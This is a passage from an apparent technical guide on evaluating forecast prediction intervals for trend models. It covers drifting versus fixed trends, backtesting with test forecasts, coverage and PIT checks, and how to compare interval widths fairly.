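Each model's standard error is about right when the data match its assumptions, but a fixed trend fitted to drifting data gives a standard error about twelve times too small. An analyst would quote growth of 2.5% with a 90% range of about 2.4% to 2.6%, when the estimates support about 1.7% to 3.3%. The standard error is too small because the formula assumes that the 100 deviations from the line are independent, but neighbouring deviations contain mostly the same past shocks.

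By contrast, a drifting model fitted to fixed-trend data has a standard error about ten times too large. In such data, every rise above the line is followed by a return to it, so the ups and downs cancel and the average yearly change depends only on the first and last observations. The standard error formula counts every change as a separate source of error, without allowing for the cancelling.

Real data may not match either model. Clements and Hendry found that, for UK national income from 1870 to 1993, the fixed trend's intervals were generally too narrow and the drifting trend's too wide.

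### Telling the two trends apart

Plotting the record against a straight line is a reasonable start. If the scatter is independent from year to year, successive observations fall on opposite sides of the line about half the time, whereas a drifting record stays on one side for long stretches. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, the SMU lecture note, calls drifting data "slow-turning" and reports that most economists find a fixed trend's intervals too optimistic, especially at longer horizons.

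However, deviations from a fixed trend can also fade slowly. Persistence is the share of a year's deviation from the line that carries over into the next year. At 0.5, half of a shock is gone after one year. At 0.9 it takes six or seven years to lose half, and at 0.97 about 23 years. At 1 the shock never fades, and the trend is a drifting trend. With s = 1 and known parameters, persistence of 0.9 gives a 90% width of 7.1 at ten years, between 3.3 for the simplest fixed trend and 10.4 for the drifting trend. The width then levels off near 7.5. *Forecasting*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, explains that intervals converge to a constant width in models whose shocks fade.

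The usual formal check is a unit-root test, which takes as its null hypothesis that shocks never fade and rejects it only if the data contradict it strongly enough. A shock with persistence 0.97 takes about 23 years to fade by half, so with a 30-year record the test will hardly ever distinguish such shocks from the permanent shocks of a drifting trend. Failing to reject the drifting trend is therefore weak evidence for it.

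Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, asked whether a unit root test helps forecasters choose a model. They simulated records with different degrees of persistence and forecast them up to 100 periods ahead in three ways: always with a drifting trend, always with a fixed trend whose persistence they estimated, and with whichever of the two the test selected. For short records, the drifting trend was often more accurate even when the true trend was fixed. Persistence is hard to estimate from few observations, and bad estimates sometimes produce forecasts that explode, so they compare using the simpler drifting trend to buying insurance against large errors.

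Letting the test choose the model worked at least as well as always using a drifting trend in almost every case. Whether it beat always using a fixed trend depended on persistence. In their simulations of 40 to 160 yearly observations, the test improved forecasts at every length when persistence was 0.97 or more. At 0.9 it helped only up to about 70 observations, and at 0.5 it made no difference. They recommend the test for yearly records of up to 70 observations, and for longer ones if shocks probably fade slowly.

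That advice concerns the accuracy of the central forecast and doesn't carry over fully to intervals. For data with persistence 0.9, a drifting trend may give a good central forecast but an interval that is much too wide at twenty years. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos argue that drifting trends are safer for long horizons because their intervals allow for more uncertainty in future growth. Chatfield gives a supporting example in which two models fitted a series plausibly, but the drifting one gave much wider intervals, which proved more realistic after a large late rise in the series. The advice to use a drifting trend is good for someone who mainly worries about outcomes falling outside the interval. Someone who must pay for width, by holding reserves or building spare capacity, might be paying for an interval 17.0 wide when one of 3.8 would be enough.

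### Trends of other shapes

A straight line and a random walk with constant average growth are the simplest cases. Other trend models have different sources of width, and some of their intervals widen much faster. The widths below are for 90% intervals with s = 1. The two rows for fixed trends include the error from estimating the coefficients on 30 years of data, and the other rows assume known parameters.

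| Trend | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed straight line | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Fixed quadratic curve | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| Drifting, constant average growth | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 14.7 |
| Drifting, growth rate also drifts | 3.3 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 29.9 |
| Drifting, growth rate drifts but is damped | 3.3 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 22.4 |

A quadratic curve adds a term for acceleration. A small error in that term barely affects the fit within the record, but its effect on the forecast grows with the square of the distance, so the variance it adds to the forecast grows with the fourth power. At twenty years, the quadratic's interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the straight line's.

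If an analyst fits the curve with R's ARIMA function, supplying the year and its square as explanatory variables, the forecast interval leaves out the error in the estimated coefficients. With independent scatter, the interval is about 3.3 wide at every horizon. Twenty years ahead, this nominal 90% interval would contain the outcome only about 38% of the time, even if the true curve were quadratic. The R package used for the visitor models has an ARIMA function that deliberately drops the constant when a model takes differences more than once. The constant would create a quadratic trend, according to the package's manual, *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models* (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

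In other models the growth rate itself wanders. Part of each year's surprise passes into the level and part into the growth rate, so that a good year raises the forecast for every later year by an increasing amount. For such models *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a textbook chapter on exponential smoothing, gives

variance = s²[1 + (h − 1)(α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6)]

where α is the share of a surprise that enters the level and β the share that enters the growth rate. With α = 1 and β = 0 this reduces to hs², the variance of a drifting trend with known constant growth. Any β above zero adds a term that grows with the cube of the horizon. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1, and even that small share doubles the width at twenty years.

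Damping slows the growth of the forecast variance. In a damped trend, each year's expected growth is a fixed fraction of the year before's. With a fraction of 0.9, the forecast flattens out after adding about nine years' worth of current growth. The variance eventually grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does with constant average growth, but faster, because a surprise in the growth rate still permanently changes the level.

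A saturating trend's intervals can narrow at longer horizons as the forecast nears the ceiling. Suppose half of households own a device, the forecaster fixes the ceiling at 100%, and the log-odds of ownership (the logarithm of the ratio of owners to non-owners) follow a drifting trend. If the log-odds rise by 0.3 a year on average, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 90% interval is 16 percentage points wide at one year, 22 at five, 11 at ten and 1 at twenty.

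The twenty-year interval is that narrow because the forecaster assumed a value for the ceiling. If the true ceiling could lie anywhere between 70% and 100%, the far forecast would have to span most of those 30 points, however precisely the speed of growth was estimated. The ceiling is hard to estimate from a record that hasn't yet begun to bend. Statisticians have struggled to put reliable intervals around such curves. Chatfield cites a study in which Meade and Islam tried three methods and found the intervals from one of them, based on resampling past errors, "far too narrow".

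Prophet's default trend is a chain of straight segments whose slope changes at breakpoints. To forecast, the software simulates future breaks with the same average frequency and size as those it fitted in the past, and the spread of the simulated trends accounts for most of the interval's width. Allowing more breaks makes the model fit the past more closely, but it also widens the forecast intervals, because the more breaks the model fits in the past, the more it simulates in the future. Prophet's documentation suggests treating this widening as a sign of overfitting.

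The assumed break rate greatly affects interval width at long horizons. Suppose the parameters are known, the scatter around the line is s = 1, and each break typically changes the slope by 0.3 per year. With no future breaks, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 at any horizon. With one break every ten years on average, the standard deviation is 1.9 at a ten-year horizon and 4.8 at twenty years. With one every five years, it is 2.5 and 6.7 at the same horizons.

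A short record gives only a rough estimate of that rate. If breaks arrive at random and a 30-year record contains three, the 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from one break in 37 years to one in four. Across that range, the variance that breaks add to the forecast differs almost tenfold, and the width that variance produces differs about threefold. The documentation says that future changes probably won't match past ones in frequency and size, and that users should not expect accurate coverage from these intervals.

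## Check test forecasts against what was observed

Users of Prophet, or of any other trend model, can find out how far its coverage falls short by making test forecasts. A test forecast starts from a past origin, uses only earlier data and covers years whose outcomes the forecaster now knows. The earlier check of the two visitor models was a small test of this kind, but all its forecasts started from 2015. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a single origin gives only one forecast per horizon, and that the errors may reflect whatever was unusual about the years that followed. In this case, those years included a boom in Australian tourism and the closure of the border.

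### How to make test forecasts

1. Choose the past origins. The first must leave enough earlier data to fit every model, and later origins usually follow at one-year steps.
2. At each origin, refit every model on the data up to that year and nothing later.
3. From each origin, forecast every horizon that matters, at the same stated level for every model.
4. For each forecast, record the origin, the horizon, both limits, the value later observed and whether the interval contained it. If it missed, record on which side.

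Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, followed this procedure with about 150 years of annual data. For growth in GDP per person, they fitted each model to the years 1871–1918 and forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Average growth over a period determines the level of GDP per person at its end, so this amounts to forecasting that level. They then moved the forecast origin forward one year at a time, refitting and forecasting again, until the forecast periods reached the end of the data in 2020. For each country, this gave 93 forecasts over 10 years, 78 over 25 years and 53 over 50 years.

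A later first origin gives better-fitted models but fewer test forecasts. In a 40-year record, starting after 15 years gives 25 test forecasts one year ahead, 16 ten years ahead and 6 twenty years ahead. Starting after 25 years gives 15, 6 and none at the same horizons. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, required 20 years of data before their first forecast of Lake Huron's water level, and 100 years for the date of Kyoto's cherry blossom, whose record goes back to the ninth century.

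Each refit can use a growing window, which keeps all the data from the start of the record, or a fixed-length window, which drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. Most practitioners favour the growing window, especially for short records, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025). A fixed-length window makes sense if the early decades followed a different pattern, but then the final forecast should leave out the old data too. Otherwise the tests measure the coverage of a different procedure from the one that produces the final forecast.

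With a growing window, forecasting is also harder from early origins than from the present one, because the models have less data. If a drifting trend's 90% intervals leave out the uncertainty in the growth rate, then even when the model is exactly right, the intervals ten years ahead contain the outcome about 80% of the time with 15 years of data and about 86% with 40. Poor coverage from early origins may therefore overstate the problem with today's forecast.

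### Keep later information out

Statistical offices revise their figures, which can distort a test forecast. Suppose an office estimated a city's 2010 population at 500,000 and cut this to 488,000 after a census. A drifting trend forecasts from the last observation, so a test forecast that uses today's figure for 2010 starts 12,000 lower than a forecast made before the revision. Evaluators should reconstruct the data as they stood at each origin, before later revisions, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models. This is often impossible for long records. Lunsford and West had only the latest version of each series, so their tests leave out the effect of revisions, as they acknowledge. The forecaster should also decide in advance whether the first published figure or the final one counts as the outcome.

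Processing the record can cause the same problem. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into earlier and later parts. A centred five-year average for 2010 includes the figures for 2011 and 2012, so a model fitted to smoothed data "up to 2010" has already used data from two of the years it is meant to forecast.

The analyst's own knowledge is harder to exclude. Someone who sets a ceiling, a number of trend breaks or a window length after looking at the whole record has used the test years to design the model, and its coverage in those years will look better than it should. Picking the best of several models has a similar effect. Suppose five models' 90% intervals each really contain 80% of outcomes, and an analyst tests each model on 20 independent forecasts. Any one of them has a 21% chance of at least 18 hits, which would look like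 perfect coverage. If the models' hits are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the five does this well is 68%. (Models tested on the same years tend to miss together, so the real chance is lower, but the winner's coverage is still biased upwards.)

The usual remedy is to choose settings and models on the earlier test years and measure coverage only on the later ones. With 20 test years, this might leave ten for each purpose. An analyst with too few years to split can instead write every choice down as a rule and apply it again at each forecast origin, although hindsight may still have influenced the rule.

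Some forecasting software comes already trained by a company on a large collection of past series that may include the test years, and refitting doesn't solve this problem. Unusually small errors, which evaluators sometimes take as a sign of memorisation, also occur when a series is smooth. Testing on outcomes from after the training date is a stronger safeguard, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The same is true for any trend model. Forecasts published or filed before the outcome are the cleanest evidence, though few people have kept long-horizon ones.

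### Why leaving out one year at a time doesn't test a forecast

In leave-one-out validation, a common way to check a statistical model, the analyst refits the model to all observations but one, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. With a yearly record, this means predicting 2005 from data that include 2004 and 2006. Bürkner and colleagues explain that this uses future data to predict the past, which makes the model look too accurate.

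Forecasting can be much harder than filling in a missing year. Suppose a drifting trend has a known growth rate and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 1. If one year is missing, the years on either side narrow it down to a 90% range 2.3 wide. A forecast has data on only one side, so its 90% range is 3.3 wide for next year and 10.4 wide for ten years ahead. Leave-one-out validation checks only the range for a missing year.

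A wrong model can therefore pass a test on left-out years. If an analyst fits a straight line to 30 years of drifting data, the line passes through the middle of the record, and the estimated scatter describes how far the observations lie from it. Close to 90% of left-out years will fall inside their 90% intervals, but the model's 90% interval for ten years ahead would contain the outcome only about 46% of the time.

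Leave-future-out validation predicts each observation, or block of observations, from earlier data only. This is the same procedure as test forecasting, but Bayesian modellers use it to score the whole forecast distribution instead of counting how many observations fall inside the interval. In simulations with 200 observations, Bürkner and colleagues found that leave-one-out validation overestimated forecasting performance for every model that wasn't constant, especially models with a trend. On the Lake Huron record, the leave-one-out score was −88.9 and the leave-future-out score was −93.5, where higher is better.

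Refitting a Bayesian model at every origin can take a long time. Bürkner and colleagues reduce the work by reweighting an earlier fit as new years of data are added, and refitting only when a diagnostic shows that the approximation is becoming unreliable. For Lake Huron, they needed 3 refits for 78 forecasts, and the approximate score was −93.6. For trend models that take a second to fit, refitting at every origin is simpler.

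*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes adapting cross-validation by removing a group of related observations along with the one to be predicted, so that the prediction is about as hard as a real forecast. In a simulated series with strong persistence, this measured forecasting performance up to ten steps ahead, while leave-one-out validation did not. Hewamalage and colleagues also defend random splitting for models that predict each value only from the few values before it, provided that the errors are uncorrelated, because it makes good use of a short record. Their defence applies to predictions from recent values, not to whether a trend will hold ten years beyond the end of the data.

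### Reading a coverage figure

If 84% of a model's 90% intervals contained the outcome, the misses may have different causes, so it helps to break the result down by forecast horizon, by whether the outcome fell above or below the interval, and by when the misses happened.

The way coverage changes with the horizon can show what is wrong with the trend. By Clements and Hendry's formulas, a straight line fitted to 30 years of drifting data gives 90% intervals that contain about 74% of outcomes one year ahead, 58% at five years, 46% at ten and 35% at twenty. A drifting trend fitted to data that scatter around a line has about 90% coverage at one year and nearly 100% from five years on. Coverage that falls with the horizon suggests that shocks last longer than the model assumes, and coverage that rises towards 100% suggests that they fade.

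A calibrated 90% interval should also miss equally often on both sides, with 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) require this in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*. If an interval has the right width but its centre is half a standard deviation too high, its coverage is 86%, which looks nearly correct, but 12.6% of outcomes fall below it and only 1.6% above. Widening the interval would restore 90% coverage, but moving its centre down would do so without extra width. A few misses are weak evidence of an off-centre interval, because four misses will all fall on the same side one time in eight by chance.

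The timing of misses matters because a run of them can do more damage than the same number spread out. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, built a framework for checking it. For forecasts one period ahead, observations must fall inside the intervals at the stated rate, and misses must be independent, so that a miss this year gives no information about whether next year's interval will miss. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, describe these conditions as restrictions on the frequency and order of misses.

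Suppose 36 of 40 one-year intervals contain the outcome, exactly 90%, but the four misses come in consecutive years. A miss then follows a miss three times out of four, but follows a hit only once in 35. Christoffersen's independence test compares how well the data fit a single miss rate and two separate rates, one for years after a miss and one for years after a hit. Here the test statistic is 12.2, and independent misses would give a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. That threshold is a large-sample approximation, and Wallis (2001) examined the exact distributions of these tests in small samples. The trend has probably bent if the four misses are on the same side of their intervals, and the scatter has probably grown if they alternate between sides.

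This test compares only neighbouring years. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, look instead at the gaps between misses, which should average ten years for a 90% interval. Too many very short and very long gaps indicate that misses cluster, even if they don't come in consecutive years.

At longer horizons, hits from correct forecasts need not be independent. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 can miss because of any shock from 2001 to 2010, and one made in 2004 because of any shock from 2005 to 2014. Both are exposed to the shocks of 2005 to 2010, so a large shock in 2007 may put both outcomes outside their intervals. Only ten-year forecasts made at least ten years apart have no shocks in common. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that hits from correct forecasts h years ahead may depend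 on one another if the forecasts were made up to h − 1 years apart.

Misses from consecutive forecast origins are strongly dependent. When a drifting trend model is correct, a miss ten years ahead is followed by another from the next year's origin about 64% of the time. Five misses in a row at that horizon could therefore come from a single bad year.

### How much a short record can show

A forecaster might run ten separate tests of each model's 90% interval and reject any model whose interval contains the observed value seven times or fewer. This rule will reject about 7% of models whose intervals are correct. It will also accept about 38% of models whose intervals really cover only 70%, which means they miss three times as often as they should.

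More tests help, but slowly. Each row below uses a cut-off that wrongly rejects a correct 90% interval about 4% to 7% of the time:

| Independent tests | Reject the model at | Correct interval rejected | Interval that covers 80% accepted | Interval that covers 70% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 hits or fewer | 7% | 68% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 63% | 24% |
| 30 | 24 or fewer | 7% | 43% | 8% |
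| 50 | 41 or fewer | 6% | 31% | 2% |

A 90% interval that covers only 80% of outcomes misses twice as often as it should, but a check on 20 test forecasts will usually fail to detect this. Passing a coverage test on a short record is therefore weak evidence that the model is calibrated, while a clear failure, such as 11 hits out of 20, is strong evidence that it isn't. Financial risk managers have the same problem even with far more data. Christoffersen and Pelletier write that the 1998 tests have relatively little power in realistic small samples, meaning two to four years of daily figures.

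Long horizons make the shortage of tests worse. A hundred forecasts, made yearly for a century and each looking 25 years ahead, contain only four separate windows, because forecasts made less than 25 years apart share shocks. A correct 90% interval contains the outcome in all four windows about 66% of the time, but a nominal 90% interval that actually covers 70% does so 24% of the time, so four out of four still leaves considerable doubt about the interval's coverage.

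The forecasts between those four origins still add something, because each new origin swaps an old year's shock for a new one. For a correct drifting trend with a known growth rate, we can calculate how many independent forecasts would estimate the coverage of its 90% intervals equally well:

| Record | Horizon | Test forecasts | Separate windows | Equivalent independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
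| 40 years, first origin after 15 | 1 year | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| | 5 years | 21 | 5 | 8 |
| | 10 years | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| | 20 years | 6 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 150 years, first origin after 48 | 10 years | 93 | 10 | 20 |
| | 25 years | 78 | 4 | 7 |
| | 50 years | 53 | 2 | 3 |

The 150-year rows match the design of Lunsford and West, who used 68% intervals, and the spread of the coverage rates they found is about what those rows imply. For variables such as GDP growth, which tend to return to an average, they tested a model in which each year's value depends partly on the year before. Half of its coverage rates lay between 61% and 80% at ten years, and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. If the model were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would put half of the rates between roughly 61% and 75% at ten years, and between 56% and 80% at 25 years. So a coverage rate of 55% for one country at 25 years is no reason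 to think the model suits that country badly.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, offer one formal way to handle overlap. The analyst divides forecasts h years ahead into h groups, each with origins h years apart, and tests every group separately at a stricter threshold. With 93 ten-year forecasts, this gives ten groups of nine or ten. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each group gets a threshold of 0.5%, so a 90% interval fails in a group only if it misses at least five times. An interval that really covers 70% would fail in any one group only about 10% to 15% of the time. Diebold and colleagues accept that the method is inefficient and recommend it for the huge datasets of high-frequency finance, which yearly forecasters don't have.

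### What pooling many series adds

A forecaster with one short record can use similar records as additional evidence. Lunsford and West tested their models on 136 series, covering ten economic variables in 7 to 18 countries each. If the series were independent, 17 countries with the equivalent of seven 25-year forecasts each would give about 119 independent tests, enough to distinguish 80% coverage from 90% most of the time.

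Wars, depressions and pandemics hit many countries in the same years, so their forecast intervals miss in the same years. If hits (observations that fall inside the interval) have correlation r between any two countries, then m countries give as much information about coverage as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, 17 countries count as about four independent ones, 100 count as 4.8, and no number of countries can count as more than five. Only adding years, which bring new shocks, can get past that limit.

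Christoffersen and Pelletier describe the same problem in the daily loss forecasts of six large US commercial banks. The forecasts were cautious on average, with fewer losses beyond the banks' limits than expected. But those losses were large and clustered, both in time and across banks. A supervisor who only counted the misses in the pooled records would have found the average acceptable and overlooked the main danger, which was the size and clustering of the losses.

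Pooling can also let later information into a test. If a model learns from all the series together, and one series runs to 2021 while another's test forecasts start in 2018, the fit already includes the pandemic. Hewamalage and colleagues advise making sure that no series in the fitting data extends into another's test period. Ending the fitting data for every series on the same date does this.

### The probability integral transform

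The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability a model gave to a value at or below the one observed. It shows where in the forecast distribution an outcome fell, which a count of how many outcomes fell inside the intervals leaves out. The 2025 count of 8.3 million visitors was at the centre of the fixed trend's forecast, so that model's PIT is about 0.5. The drifting trend's PIT is about 0.34. In 2016 the visitor count was above both models' upper limits, and both PITs are above 0.99.

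The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. A 90% interval with equal tails contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, and a 50% interval does when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, so checking the PIT checks all such intervals at once. If the forecasts are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Diebold and colleagues prove that for forecasts one period ahead they are also independent.

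A histogram of PIT values shows what kind of error a model makes. Intervals that are too narrow leave too many outcomes near the ends, which gives a U shape. Intervals that are too wide put too many in the middle and give a hump, and an off-centre forecast gives a slope. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, illustrate these shapes with simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The shares below follow from the distributions they use:

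| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Spread too small (0.75 instead of 1) | 17% | 15% | 17% | 78% |
| Spread too large (2 instead of 1) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Centre too high by 0.5 | 22% | 18% | 4% | 86% |

The last row shows a biased forecast that a coverage check would probably pass and a histogram would expose, given enough data.

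Yearly records seldom provide enough test forecasts for a detailed PIT histogram. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew 100,000 outcomes, but with 20 test forecasts and ten bars, the expected count is only two per bar. Any given bar then has a 12% chance of being empty, even if the model is perfect. Three or four bars are more sensible. The histogram is even less reliable at long horizons, because overlapping forecasts have similar PIT values and a single shock can fill one bar.

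Even so, the sizes of the errors can reveal a problem more often than a count of hits. Suppose a model's forecast spread is so small that its 90% intervals really cover 70%. With 20 independent tests, counting hits with the cut-off above detects this 76% of the time. Dividing each error by the forecast's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up detects it about 90% of the time, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. This gain depends on the errors following a normal distribution, since one extreme year can greatly inflate the sum of squares but counts as only one miss.

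A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, four very different forecasters all passed this check. Diebold and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary forecasting. They simulated 8,000 values from a process that alternates between calm and turbulent spells, like a stock market. They estimated the overall distribution of the first 4,000 and used it as the forecast for each of the other 4,000. The PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but PIT values far from the middle had a strong tendency to follow one another. Errors in turbulent and calm spells had cancelled in the histogram, as they can in average coverage.

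### Correct on average, wrong for a subgroup

The same cancellation can occur between groups of series. Suppose a forecaster tests a population model on 200 cities, and 180 of the 90% intervals contain the outcome. If those 180 include 150 of the 160 large cities but only 30 of the 40 small ones, coverage is 94% for large cities and 75% for small ones. The overall 90% would mislead a small town planning a school. Likewise, a fertility model can have the right coverage across all countries but badly wrong coverage for one group of them.

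Allen and colleagues call average coverage a relatively weak check for this reason. Ideally, an interval would have the right coverage given everything known when the forecaster issued it. Nobody can test that in full, so analysts group the forecasts by period, region, size or interval width and check the coverage of each group. Grouping by width is useful for trend models because it tests whether the width of the intervals matches the actual uncertainty. With 90% intervals, the narrowest third should contain 90% of their outcomes, and so should the widest third.

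The groups must depend only on what the forecaster knew at the forecast origin, because grouping by the outcome makes good forecasts look bad. If an analyst checks only the years when visitor numbers rose unusually fast, many outcomes will be above the upper limits even if the intervals are correct, since correct intervals are most likely to miss in those years. Grouping by recession years has the same flaw if the forecasts were made before anyone knew that a recession was coming.

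Splitting the tests into groups also leaves less data for each check. Forty small cities are enough to detect that coverage is only 75% if their outcomes are independent, but a regional downturn could cause several of the ten misses at once. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent groups, each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, a model that is calibrated in all of them has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. It is safer to choose the few groups that matter for the decision before looking at the results, and to test any failure found by searching on later outcomes.

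## Put the widths on an equal footing

Two models' interval widths may not be comparable even if both models pass their coverage checks, because the widths may measure different things. Software packages differ in what they report as a "90% interval", and forecasters seldom publish every choice behind their intervals.

### Make the intervals describe the same thing

Every row of the table gives the interval width ten years ahead for the same model, a drifting trend whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

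| What the interval describes | Width |
|---|---|
| The value in year ten | 10.4 |
| The average of the ten yearly values | 6.5 |
| Average yearly growth over the ten years | 1.0 |
| The value in year ten, at the 80% level | 8.1 |
| The value in the same year, forecast five years earlier | 12.7 |
| The value in year ten, with a growth rate estimated from 30 years of data | 12.0 |
| The value in year ten, as part of a band meant to hold all ten years | 16.3 |

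(Unless a row states otherwise, the level is 90% and the forecaster knows the growth rate.)

For a fixed trend, an interval for the trend line can be less than half as wide as one for a single observation, so it also matters which one a range describes. Each needs its own coverage test. In simulations in *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models* (2023), 90% intervals for the actual future value contained it between 89.1% and 90.2% of the time in every design. Intervals for its expected value fell short of their nominal coverage in the weakest designs when the sample was small.

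Averages have narrower intervals than single years because ups and downs partly cancel. An analyst can convert an interval for average growth, such as Lunsford and West's, into one for total growth by multiplying its limits by the horizon. If the interval for average growth over 25 years is one percentage point wide, the interval for the logarithm of the final level is 0.25 wide, which puts the upper limit about 28% above the lower. This conversion doesn't work for an average or total of yearly levels, because its uncertainty depends on how errors in different years are correlated. For the same reason, correct coverage in each year doesn't ensure correct coverage of a total. *SAGA* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for each year its model forecasts, but only test results for the lifetime total.

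If the errors follow a normal distribution, intervals are easy to convert from one stated level to another, since a 90% interval is 1.28 times as wide as an 80% one. With heavier tails the ratio is larger (1.39 for a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom), so it is safer to use the software to compute the interval at the level you want.

The models should also be compared using the same forecast origin and the same data. With the same drifting trend, the interval for 2035 is 22% wider if the forecast is made in 2020 than if it is made in 2025. If the interval allows for error in the growth rate, its width ten years ahead is 13.4 with 15 years of data and 11.6 with 40. A model may therefore have narrower intervals only because it was fitted to a longer record.

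The models' intervals should also include the same sources of uncertainty. If a package leaves out the error in the growth rate, the analyst can add the missing variance by hand, using the formulas given earlier.

When a forecast is skewed, the width of its 90% interval depends on how the excluded 10% is split between the two tails. An equal-tailed interval leaves 5% on each side, while the shortest interval is the narrowest range that holds 90% of the probability, as *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) sets out. If a forecast has a median of 100 and the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the equal-tailed interval runs from 44 to 228 and the shortest from 31 to 195. The shortest is 11% narrower, although both come from the same forecast.

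Finally, some bands are meant to contain a whole path rather than each period separately. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) builds such bands by dividing the permitted 10% of misses among the forecast periods. With 12 months, each month gets a 99.2% interval, which is 60% wider than a 90% interval if errors are normal. The extra width is useful because, as *FARCH* (2026) points out, a band for a daily curve can have the right coverage at each half-hour while almost never containing the entire curve.

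### Ratios or differences

An interval of ±0.4 in natural logarithms runs from 67 to 149 around a median of 100, and from 134 to 298 around a median of 200. The width doubles from 82 to 164, but the relative uncertainty is the same, because the upper limit is 2.23 times the lower in both cases. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower measures relative uncertainty, and the difference between them measures absolute uncertainty.

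Comparing interval widths in units can rank models differently from comparing them as ratios. Suppose one model has a median of 100 and an interval of ±0.4 in natural logarithms, which runs from 67 to 149. Its rival has a median of 200 and an interval of ±0.3, which runs from 148 to 270. The first model's interval is narrower in units (82 against 122), but the rival's has the smaller ratio of upper to lower bound (1.82 against 2.23). Coverage doesn't help in choosing between the two comparisons, because it is the same whether or not the outcomes and intervals are converted to logarithms.

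Ratios suit quantities that grow by percentages. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error in the logarithm of such a forecast equals the error in its average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. An interval of ±0.4 on the log scale ten years ahead therefore means ±0.04 in average yearly growth, for a town of 5,000 or a country of 50 million. In ordinary units, growth-rate errors of the same size can produce forecast errors of different sizes. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows at a continuous rate of 5% a year, it reaches 165 after ten years. A forecast based on 3% growth is 30 too low, and one based on 7% is 37 too high.

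Differences suit decisions that depend on units, such as how many school places to build or how many megawatts to install. Small counts often need a scale between units and percentages. If the variance of yearly births equals their mean, a town averaging 100 births has a standard deviation of 10, and a town averaging 400 has one of 20. The larger town's interval is then twice as wide in births but half as wide in percentage terms. Bosse and colleagues note that taking square roots evens out the scatter in such data.

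Rescoring forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub in logarithms changed the ranking of the models, whether the forecasts were grouped by date, place or target. The log scale penalised models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak. It is therefore best to choose the scale based on the decision at hand, before seeing which model it favours.

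### Intervals for a date

Some forecasts give the date when a quantity will cross a threshold, such as the year a city reaches a million inhabitants. An uncertainty of ±2 units in the level becomes ±2 years for a trend that climbs one unit a year, and ±6 months for one that climbs four. The date looks more precise for the faster trend, even though the forecaster is equally unsure of both levels.

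Suppose two drifting trends have known growth rates and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 1. One grows by 1 unit a year and has 10 units to climb, and the other grows by 4 units a year and has 40 to climb, so both should arrive in about ten years. Their intervals for the level in any given year are equally wide, but the 90% interval for the arrival time runs from 5.7 to 15.9 years for the slower trend and from 8.8 to 11.4 years for the faster one.

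Two models of the same record often give different growth rates, which alone can make their date intervals differ. Comparing their intervals for the level in a fixed year avoids the problem.

A date interval may also have no upper end. If a forecaster estimates growth of 0.15 a year from 30 yearly changes with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18, and true growth could easily be negative. The series then has about a one in seven chance of never reaching a threshold 10 units away. An equal-tailed 90% interval would end at the date by which arrival is 95% likely, but no such date exists. The probability of crossing by a stated year always exists, so forecasters can compare two models on that instead.

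### Stretch each model's intervals to the stated level

Even when two intervals describe the same quantity on the same scale, one model's may contain 75% of outcomes and the other's 92%. Recalibration removes that difference by stretching or shrinking each model's intervals until their coverage in test forecasts matches the stated level:

1. For each test forecast, divide the distance from the interval's centre to the outcome by half the interval's width. A ratio above 1 is a miss.
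2. Sort the ratios for each horizon separately. The factor for a 90% interval is the ratio that 90% of them don't exceed, such as the 18th smallest of 20.
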